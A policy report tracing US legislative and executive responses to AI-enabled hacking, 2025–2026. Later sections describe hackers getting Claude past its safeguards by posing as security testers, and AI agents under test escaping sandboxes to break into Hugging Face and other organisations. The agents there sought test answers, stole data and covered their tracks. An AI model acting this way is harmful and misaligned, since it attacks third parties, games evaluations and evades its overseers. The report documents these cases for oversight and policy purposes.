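Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or sharing more. If so, the damage would be easy to miss, because nobody can count the warnings that companies decide not to send. The uncertainty could also affect AI developers more than security companies, which have exchanged such information for years.

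### Why the renewals have been so short

The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He will support a long-term renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to the agency CISA's past work on online disinformation. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials.

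The 2015 law is a poor place to settle Paul's concern about government pressure on speech, because the law deals with technical information about cyber threats rather than social media posts. That concern may deserve its own bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the Trump administration, which also criticised the agency's disinformation work, has asked Congress for a straightforward extension of the law.

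Three bills to renew the law predate Anthropic's disclosure. Peters has sponsored two that would extend it through fiscal 2035, one without changes and one that would rename it. In the House, Garbarino's committee unanimously approved his bill, which would renew the law through 2035 with some changes. Roll Call reported in October 2026 that Garbarino's bill had not reached the House floor.

The House has nevertheless included a ten-year extension of the 2015 law in its defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so supporters of other measures often try to attach them to it. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate version contains no extension, and Paul has objected to earlier attempts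 to add one.

On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have little time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. In the passages Starks quotes, they cited "recent incidents" without naming the Claude campaign, and by then they could have meant many others.

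If the negotiators leave the extension out, the law will again depend on a funding bill. On 30 November, less than two weeks before the deadline, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another temporary bill as the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested funding the government until 31 March 2027, while some Democrats preferred February. If Congress treats the 2015 law as it did in September, companies will get another few months of protection.

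The dispute could become easier to settle in 2027 if the Senate committee gets a new chair. Paul can stay as chair if Republicans control the Senate, but he could move to the health committee. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat is Maggie Hassan, who supports his original ten-year bill and wrote to the National Cyber Director about the Claude campaign.

### Whether the law covers misuse of a company's own model

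The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as signs of malicious scanning, methods of getting past security controls and descriptions of the harm an incident caused. Most of what a victim or another developer would have needed from Anthropic in September 2025 fits this definition reasonably well. The hackers' internet addresses, the weaknesses they exploited and the hidden accounts they created were ordinary evidence of a break-in, even though Anthropic found it in the records of an AI product.

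The hackers' pretence of being security testers is a harder case. An AI company could argue that this was a method of defeating a security control. But the statute is aimed at controls that protect a computer system or its data from attack, and Claude's safeguards were protecting other people's systems from Claude. A court might accept the company's argument, but a cautious lawyer would probably prefer clearer wording.

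Daniel has a similar view. He told Roll Call that the law should be updated, although he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. His example was a distillation attack, in which someone trains a competing model on the answers of another company's model without permission. This takes something valuable from the developer without necessarily breaking into any computer. He wants a medium-term renewal of the current text to give Congress time to write new definitions. The business groups want a ten-year renewal, during which Congress could still amend the law but would have no deadline for doing so.

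Better definitions would not solve two other problems. The law protects a developer only for sharing information, so a victim could still sue over the weak safeguards that allowed an attack. Sharing is also voluntary, so even an updated version of the law would have helped only if Anthropic had wanted to share.

### Bills to put CAISI into law

Graham asked Congress to make CAISI permanent, and both chambers have bills to do so. The Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, came first. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 26 February with Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. It went to the Commerce Committee, and no later vote on it is known.

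The centre would develop voluntary practices and assess AI systems using information that was public or that companies chose to provide. After consulting CISA (which the bill mistakenly calls the Cybersecurity and *Information* Security Agency), it would also recommend practices for handling cyber incidents that involve AI. These could help an organisation respond to an attack like the one in 2025, but the bill would not give the centre power to demand a developer's account records.

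The idea for the bill predated the campaign. An earlier version, covering the centre under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, had passed the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress. The Office of Senator Young (2026) linked the bill to Trump's AI Action Plan, an advisory committee's recommendations and a law that Young and Cantwell wrote in 2020.

The House bill has advanced further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 a week later. It would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. MeriTalk traces Obernolte's plan to the recommendations of an AI task force that he helped lead in the previous Congress.

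Members at the committee's meeting disagreed more about the centre's funding than about whether it should exist. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, twice the $10 million maximum Congress provided for fiscal 2026. Obernolte considered this too little for the centre's responsibilities. He offered an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported more money but wanted to decide the amount later.

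An authorisation only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation each year, so even a much larger authorisation would not guarantee the centre more staff.

The House Science Committee accepted an amendment from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, on developing standards for AI agents. Another amendment, from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, would have the centre follow trends in AI that carries out AI research by itself. Standards for agents could be useful if they covered how developers check a customer's identity or connect suspicious activity across accounts, since the Chinese group exploited weaknesses in both. The committee's summary does not say what the standards would include.

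Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also proposed putting CAISI into law as part of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. They released a draft for comment on 4 June. It would provide $300 million for the centre over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, or $100 million a year, the same amount Obernolte later asked for in committee. The draft may show more clearly than the committee bill what he thinks the centre needs.

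### Transparency and reporting rules

The Great American AI Act would also partly meet Graham's recommendation for transparency standards. AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they manage the risks of their most advanced models, along with reports assessing those risks. They would also have to hire independent organisations, approved by CAISI, to check that they comply. Graham had asked for "light-touch" standards and did not propose outside auditors.

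An auditor might have noticed that Anthropic's safeguards struggled to connect activity across many accounts. That would depend on whether audits tested the safeguards or only checked that a company had published the required documents. Cybersecurity Dive describes audits of compliance with the transparency rules, which suggests they would only check the documents.

GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years and renew the 2015 information-sharing law through fiscal 2035. Scott Wiener had feared that Congress would override state laws without replacing them. The draft does offer a replacement, but combining so many subjects gives opponents more reasons to vote against it. The sponsors later introduced the audit and transparency rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. In mid-September,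 *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

The House Science Committee also approved the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would consult CISA and set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws and failures in AI systems. The institute would also help to develop common definitions and a national database. None of the witnesses had asked for this, but it comes closer than their proposals to addressing whether developers should have to report serious misuse, a question nobody put to them.

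The programme might accept a report about a case like Anthropic's. The company could report the trick that got past Claude's safeguards as a flaw, and other developers could then check whether it worked on their own models. However, reporting would still be voluntary, and a database of flaws is a slow way to warn organisations already under attack.

Royal Hansen preferred voluntary industry standards, which do not require legislation. The committee's amendment on standards for agents could increase government support for developing such standards. Another bill the committee approved that day would create voluntary templates for documenting how AI models are built and tested. The bill overlaps slightly with Michael Coates's proposal that software suppliers disclose which models they use, but it would not require this disclosure.

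### Chip sales to China

Congress had already dropped one proposal to restrict chip sales before the hearing. In October 2025, the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. The White House reportedly resisted, and negotiators removed the provision that December. The Senate had approved the provision a month before Anthropic announced the campaign, so it was not a response to the campaign.

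Ricketts and Coons had introduced the SAFE Chips Act less than two weeks before the hearing. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. Neither bill is known to have become law.

At the hearing, Magaziner used the campaign to argue against the H200 sale, but he is not known to have followed up with a bill. The vote in the Republican-controlled Foreign Affairs Committee suggests that Republicans' silence at the hearing did not reliably indicate the party's views on chips. But a law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump had approved the sale.

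### Help for defenders

The hearing is not known to have led to a new federal programme to supply the AI tools that Graham wanted for defenders. The White House addressed AI's hacking abilities in a 2026 executive order.

Congress mostly kept older programmes going. The February funding law extended cybersecurity grants for state and local governments until 30 September 2026, according to Morris, in *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal*. Morris says that bills to renew the programme had not reached a vote in either chamber. However, the House had passed Ogles's version in November 2025. That bill could help some local governments pay for the kind of defence Graham described, but the Senate had not yet voted on it.

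The September stopgap also extended the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which helps detect intrusions into federal civilian networks, until 11 December, as The IT Nerd (2026) notes in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*. The draft Great American AI Act includes grants for securing open-source software, which many companies build into their own products. The grants would give defenders new money if Congress passed the bill and then funded it.

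Defenders were getting less help from federal agencies in some respects. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was also adding context to only some entries in its records of software weaknesses, instead of all of them. He blamed cuts in staff and money. Bennie Thompson had complained about CISA's staff losses at the time of the hearing, and Daniel's account suggests that those losses had practical effects.

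Eddy Zervigon's request for money to replace old encryption was the proposal least related to the campaign. The House Armed Services Committee included provisions on quantum computing in the defence bill it approved by 44 votes to 12 in June, MeriTalk reports. Quantum computing had been a subject of federal policy for years, so these provisions are weak evidence of the hearing's influence.

### The working group and the investigation of Chinese models

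On the day of the hearing, Ogles suggested that his subcommittee could form a working group with industry on how AI was changing cyber threats. "You've got our attention," he told the witnesses, according to Axios. It is unclear whether the subcommittee formed the group. The closed briefings with AI companies and the June 2026 hearing may have served some of the same purpose, but a standing group could have followed up on specific questions, such as which federal agency a developer should call first.

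The House Homeland Security Committee did carry out one longer AI investigation in 2026, working with the House China committee to examine American companies that build Chinese AI models into consumer products. The committees began in April by writing to companies, including Anysphere, which made the coding tool Cursor, and published a report on 20 November.

They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Among other things, they asked where these models came from, what data went into them, and whether Chinese developers had trained them on the answers of other companies' models without permission. They also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. In the title of its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted"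 to Chinese models.

This was closer to Coates's concern about Chinese models in American software than to anything Graham had proposed. The Claude campaign raised nearly the opposite problem, with Chinese hackers using an American model. The two subjects are related, because good enough Chinese open-weight models would let hackers avoid the kind of monitoring that caught them in 2025. But the committees' stated subjects were how companies acquire and use Chinese models, not the 2025 campaign.

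Garbarino's committee showed with this investigation that it could examine an AI question for longer than a single morning. It wrote to several companies about a defined subject, worked on it for about seven months and published a report. The committee is not known to have similarly investigated when Anthropic notified the government in 2025 or how federal agencies responded.

### Each proposal in early December 2026

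| Proposal | Action | Status | Link to the 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better channels for threat intelligence | Two short renewals of the 2015 law after the hearing; ten-year extension in the House defence bill | Law in force until 11 December; Paul opposes a long renewal without his amendment | Long-term renewal bills predate the disclosure |
| Put CAISI into law | House and Senate bills; up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | House committee approved its bill on 25 June; no known vote on the Senate bill | Both efforts date from the previous Congress |
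| Transparency standards | Draft Great American AI Act, then the FRONTIER Act | Not law | None known |
| Chip export controls | GAIN AI, SAFE Chips and AI OVERWATCH Acts | GAIN AI removed from the 2025 defence bill; the others not known to be law | Magaziner cited the campaign at the hearing; GAIN AI predates the disclosure |
| AI tools for defenders | State and local cybersecurity grants extended in February | No new programme known | The grants predate the disclosure |
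| Voluntary industry standards | Standards for AI agents added to the House CAISI bill | Approved in committee | None known |
| Disclosure of AI models in software | Bill for voluntary documentation; joint investigation of Chinese models | Bill approved in committee; report published on 20 November | None known |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | Quantum computing provisions in the House defence bill | Defence bill under negotiation in November | None known |
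| Working group with industry | Ogles raised the idea in December 2025 | Unclear whether it was formed | Came directly from the hearing |

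## Stronger hacking models and the White House, April to August 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Members of Congress had spent the winter asking how one group of hackers had misused an AI agent. Now they also asked who should have a model like the new one, how fast defenders could fix the flaws it found, and what would happen once criminals and foreign spies had something similar.

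### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the company held off on a public release because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed that day. Attackers could have used the model to find and exploit the same flaws, so Anthropic first gave it to selected companies that could repair widely used software.

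That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders to make sure they were preparing for the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

Congress began with closed briefings. On 22 April, researchers from the Department of Homeland Security let House members try "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards had been bypassed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted that both American and foreign models were included. By the end of the month, Anthropic and OpenAI had briefed the committee's staff.

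On 13 May Anthropic gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos. Logan Graham, who had testified for Anthropic in December, led the company's side. Ogles, Thompson and Delia Ramirez, by then the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, missed it, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

At the demonstration, members asked whether a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was affecting other agencies' use of the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had access to Mythos, while CISA reportedly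 did not have full access.

### The letter of 13 May

On the day of the demonstration, 35 House members wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, led the group of 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats. It included Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who were about to release their draft AI bill, and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee. Garbarino, Ogles and Thompson did not sign.

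The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), asked Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together to do seven things:

- Plan how to check, rank and fix a flood of AI-discovered software flaws.
- Identify the software that many other systems depend on, without publishing a list of targets.
- Help operators of critical infrastructure install and test fixes.
- Decide which findings to publish and which to share only with vetted defenders.
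- Set up a voluntary system that gives those defenders early access to new models.
- Watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, and brief Congress promptly about them.
- Name any legal barriers that Congress should remove.

The members wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

The Hassan–Ernst letter had mostly asked Cairncross what had happened in one campaign, while the May letter proposed that CISA lead on fixing flaws and that CAISI help evaluate models. It also listed specific changes to the law for Cairncross to consider, including updates to the 2015 information-sharing law, federal accreditation for defenders, and an emergency power to patch software without its owner's consent. Cairncross would have found these requests harder to answer with a general statement of support.

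The letter was less useful for finding out about past attacks. The members did not mention the 2025 campaign or ask whether hackers had since used AI agents against American networks. They cited a report that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos through an outside vendor's system, but did not ask who those users were or when Anthropic had noticed them.

Other members also wrote to the executive branch that spring. In a letter of 7 May (Senate Democrats, 2026), Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan to protect state and local governments by 1 July. He complained that CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, praised senior officials for their handling of Mythos, according to *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). He also asked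 for a staff briefing within 60 days and for ideas on how Congress could support them (Banks, 2026).

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity 20 days after the Latta letter. The order set up a voluntary way for the government to see powerful models early. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that these provisions did not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

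Several parts of the order resembled what the House members had asked for:

| Request in the Latta letter | Closest part of the executive order |
|---|---|
| Coordinate reports of software flaws, with CISA in the lead | A clearinghouse for flaws and fixes, with the Treasury in the lead |
| Early access for vetted defenders | A voluntary framework for choosing trusted partners |
| Watch for jumps in hacking, weapons-related science and AI research | Classified tests of hacking ability only |
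| Help critical infrastructure install fixes | Wider access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities |
| Rules on which sensitive findings to publish | No equivalent |
| Prompt briefings for Congress | No equivalent |
| A list of laws that Congress should change | No equivalent |

The letter may have encouraged the White House, but officials were already working on the subject. The members cited a 30 April report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. Schumer wrote a week later that the White House had reportedly begun meetings on its security priorities. The order also left out the two requests that would have given Congress a continuing role.

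The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new money, and let developers decline to take part. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its budget for the next fiscal year. Congress could have addressed any of these gaps through legislation or funding.

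### The hearing of 4 June

Ogles's subcommittee held its hearing on AI security two days after the order. He told the witnesses that CISA's role in carrying out the order would be a "central oversight question" in the months ahead. No CISA official was on the panel. Seth Magaziner said, according to Hendrix's transcript, that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had appeared the day before.

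The four witnesses were Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group; Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser whose company, Corridor, sells security tools for AI-written software; and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Only four lawmakers asked questions, but each had more than one turn and could follow up more than lawmakers had in December.

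Magaziner questioned the voluntary approach. He said Anthropic had done the right thing by warning defenders about Mythos before any wider release, but asked what would stop another developer from selling a similar model to the highest bidder. Large financial institutions had told him that Mythos found thousands of flaws they hadn't known about. He wanted "some kind of a process" that did not depend on a company's goodwill.

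Cable preferred to keep the process voluntary and get models to defenders widely and quickly. He said openly downloadable models were only a couple of months behind the best ones, so attackers would soon have similar abilities anyway. By his figures, Anthropic had disclosed about 1,500 flaws found with Mythos, and software makers had fixed only 6 percent of them, or about 90, so even a compulsory 30-day review would probably not give defenders enough time. But a review could let defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first, and the government would at least know that a powerful model was coming.

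Joyce described a problem that reviewing new models would not solve. Google had for the first time found evidence that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. They had built their own software around an existing model, without using Mythos or any other restricted model. The Chinese group in 2025 had also relied heavily on a framework it built around Claude.

*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) argues that the new models should not have surprised anyone. Meserole cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a programming test would reach 87 percent a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 percent, and Mythos scored 93. He also noted that researchers had used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws in spring 2025 and that Google had found about 20 that summer. This is good evidence that AI's abilities had been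 growing for some time. However, an increase from 20 flaws to thousands in less than a year could overwhelm the people who have to fix them, even if experts expected it.

Meserole also said that his group's members had not discussed how to stop foreign companies from copying their models through distillation, because they feared breaking antitrust law. Ogles asked the witnesses to send him ideas for changing the law.

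Ramirez asked who would be legally responsible if an AI agent protecting a city's water system made a mistake and shut it down. Guariglia did not know who would be responsible or how residents could seek redress. Ramirez also pointed out that CISA still had not finished its incident-reporting rule, so Congress lacked basic information about what hackers were attacking.

Nobody mentioned the Claude Code campaign by name. Ogles, who had presided over the December hearing where Graham described a real case, asked his colleagues to "imagine a Chinese state cyber actor" with a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws. His example differed somewhat from the real case because Mythos was much more capable, but he could have used that case to ask what federal agencies had learned from it. Meserole told members that state-linked hackers had used AI agents at every stage of an attack, but the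 Anthropic report he cited in writing was an earlier one, from August 2025.

The House Homeland Security Committee's summary of the hearing, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), quotes answers to questions from Ogles and Vince Fong, a California Republican. It leaves out the debate over mandatory reviews, the most important policy disagreement of the morning.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

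On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

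| Date in 2026 | Executive branch and Anthropic | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce imposed the controls; Anthropic disabled both models | – |
| 18 June | Talks continued | Four House members sent Lutnick 12 questions |
| 26 June | Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 | Deadline for Lutnick's reply |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | – |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | – |
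| By 17 July | A senior Commerce official testified | House Foreign Affairs members questioned him |
| 3 August | – | Five senators sent nine questions to six officials |

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government published no technical evidence for outsiders to check this. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the government before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, so joining a voluntary review had not protected Anthropic from a sudden order.

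Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department notify a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export-control expert who said the department had never used the first power.

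Neither power clearly fit the order. The regulation concerns specific countries, but the order covered every foreign national. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but not the model itself. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

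The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with software whose original code a skilled person can recover. The rules do not treat giving such software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive, but no court is known to have settled the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

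Four days after the Trump administration's Anthropic order, Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee, told CyberScoop that he had not been briefed on the reasons for it. Garbarino said the administration was right to treat stronger hacking models as a security issue, but warned against cutting off defenders who needed them. Thompson called the approach ad hoc, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026).

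Two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick the most precise questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what technical tests supported the order, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process that the 2018 law requires for identifying an emerging technology.

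Members got a partial answer in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to discuss his budget. He said there had been no interagency review and that an order of this kind did not need one. In S&P Global's (2026) account, he explained this by comparing the order with ordinary licence applications and did not address the notice requirement in the 2018 law.

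Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by complaining to the White House. Amazon had told the government that its researchers might have found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to a news article posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Kessler would not confirm the complaint and said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June executive order, even though its framework was voluntary.

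The department lifted the controls after Anthropic made several commitments. According to a letter that Reuters had seen, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report any malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

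The last commitment resembles a legal duty to report misuse, and would probably have covered the Claude Code campaign if it had been in force in autumn 2025. But the administration obtained it from one company in private talks, while that company's newest products were unavailable. A law could have applied the same duty to every large developer and specified what they had to report and how quickly.

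### The senators' letter of 3 August

Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to Lutnick, Cairncross and four other senior officials about how the administration was making these decisions. They accepted that it might have had real security concerns in June, but objected that it had acted under undisclosed standards and settled the matter privately. They also noted that OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model after talks with officials, without any published order.

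In the letter, released by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), the senators reminded the officials that Congress had given the executive branch its power over exports. They wrote that an administration using that power must "keep Congress fully apprised". They asked for the standards and legal authority behind any future restriction, the officials responsible, and a way for companies to challenge a decision. They also asked how the government would tell an isolated jailbreak from a serious danger, and what legal authority it had to press a company informally to change a model. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

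The senators also thought the administration could be too passive, and cited a July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models that were being tested. Their argument that sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models was plausible, but some of their evidence was weak. They noted that a Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the June order, but share prices rise for many reasons. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026) reported that none of the offices they wrote to immediately responded to a request for comment.

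### Whether Congress was shaping policy

Congress mostly reacted to decisions made by others, and members usually learned of them afterwards. Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview and chose the first companies to use it. The White House designed the system for reviewing new models, and the Commerce Department shut down two of them and then negotiated their return.

The Latta letter is the best evidence that Congress had some influence, since it asked for several measures that the executive order later included. At a routine budget hearing, members also got Kessler to say publicly that other departments had not formally reviewed the June order. They were able to do this because, unlike in December, the witness worked for the department that had made the decision.

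Congress also affected events by leaving the law unclear. If it had passed the Remote Access Security Act, the Commerce Department would have had a firmer basis for controlling access to models, and Congress could have attached conditions. The House Science Committee approved its CAISI bill while the controls were in force, but the bill covered testing and standards, not who could suspend a model.

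The executive branch can act faster than Congress in an emergency. Ogles admitted at the June hearing that Congress "tends to move quite slowly" compared with AI. That is a good reason to let officials make urgent decisions, but Congress could still set the rules in advance. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models under a process set by law. Such a law could let officials suspend a dangerous model at once but require them to give the company their evidence and brief the relevant committees within days.

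## Break-ins by AI agents under test, July to December 2026

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after Anthropic restored access to its newest models, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. No person had asked them to do so.

In 2025, Anthropic had caught Chinese state hackers directing Claude Code, so members of Congress could treat the company as a witness to someone else's crime. In the July cases, no hacker had directed the agents. The developers had built them and arranged the tests, and lawmakers began asking whether the developers themselves had broken the law.

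### What the companies disclosed in July

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped the sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents were involved, and they tried to steal data and cover their tracks, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

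OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to CFO Dive. On 30 July Anthropic reported that three Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and broken into three organisations, which it did not name. The models had used simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

The earliest of these break-ins dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. In 2025 it had noticed the Chinese group within two weeks of the first confirmed attacks, so it seems to have monitored its customers more closely than its own tests.

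### The Casar letter

Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings on the day of Anthropic's disclosure. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote.

On 10 August, a week after the five Democratic senators wrote to the administration, Greg Casar of Texas and 21 other House Democrats wrote to Dario Amodei. In the letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), they asked Anthropic to release its logs of the break-ins and answer 17 questions by 24 August. They also wanted Congress to hold hearings, investigate the company's "culpability" and pass federal safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats signed this letter and a similar one to OpenAI.

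Many of the questions were about dates. The members asked when each test began, when the model got in, when Anthropic noticed and when it contacted the organisation affected. They also asked:

- why Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had not detected the break-ins, and whether Anthropic had checked its test environment
- how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had gone beyond its permitted limits, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed
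- whether Anthropic had told law enforcement or other agencies
- how close Claude had come to success when it "tried and failed" to obtain real money

The members' most technical question was about why the models had attacked real organisations. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had believed the internet they found was simulated, and it classed the cases as operational failures rather than a problem with the models' aims. Its published evidence seemed to be the models' written reasoning. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested its explanation in other ways, such as by examining the models' internal activity or repeating the runs under different conditions.

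The remedy depends on the answer. If the models were mistaken, clearer instructions and a properly closed test environment might be enough, as Anthropic suggested. If they knew the targets were real, the company would also have to change the models.

Casar's group asked for far more in its August letter than the three Republican chairmen had in November 2025, when they requested no documents or written answers. But Casar could not issue a subpoena, as one of those chairmen could have. Only Democrats signed the August letter, so Anthropic could decline to answer without much legal risk. It is unclear whether Anthropic replied.

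The letter had two weaknesses. Publishing complete logs could expose the victims' data or show other people how to repeat the attacks, so the members would have done better to ask for the logs in confidence. They also did not ask who the three organisations were, and without the names they could not check Anthropic's account with the victims.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Its audit and transparency rules came from the June draft of the Great American AI Act, so they predate OpenAI's disclosure, which came two days before the bill.

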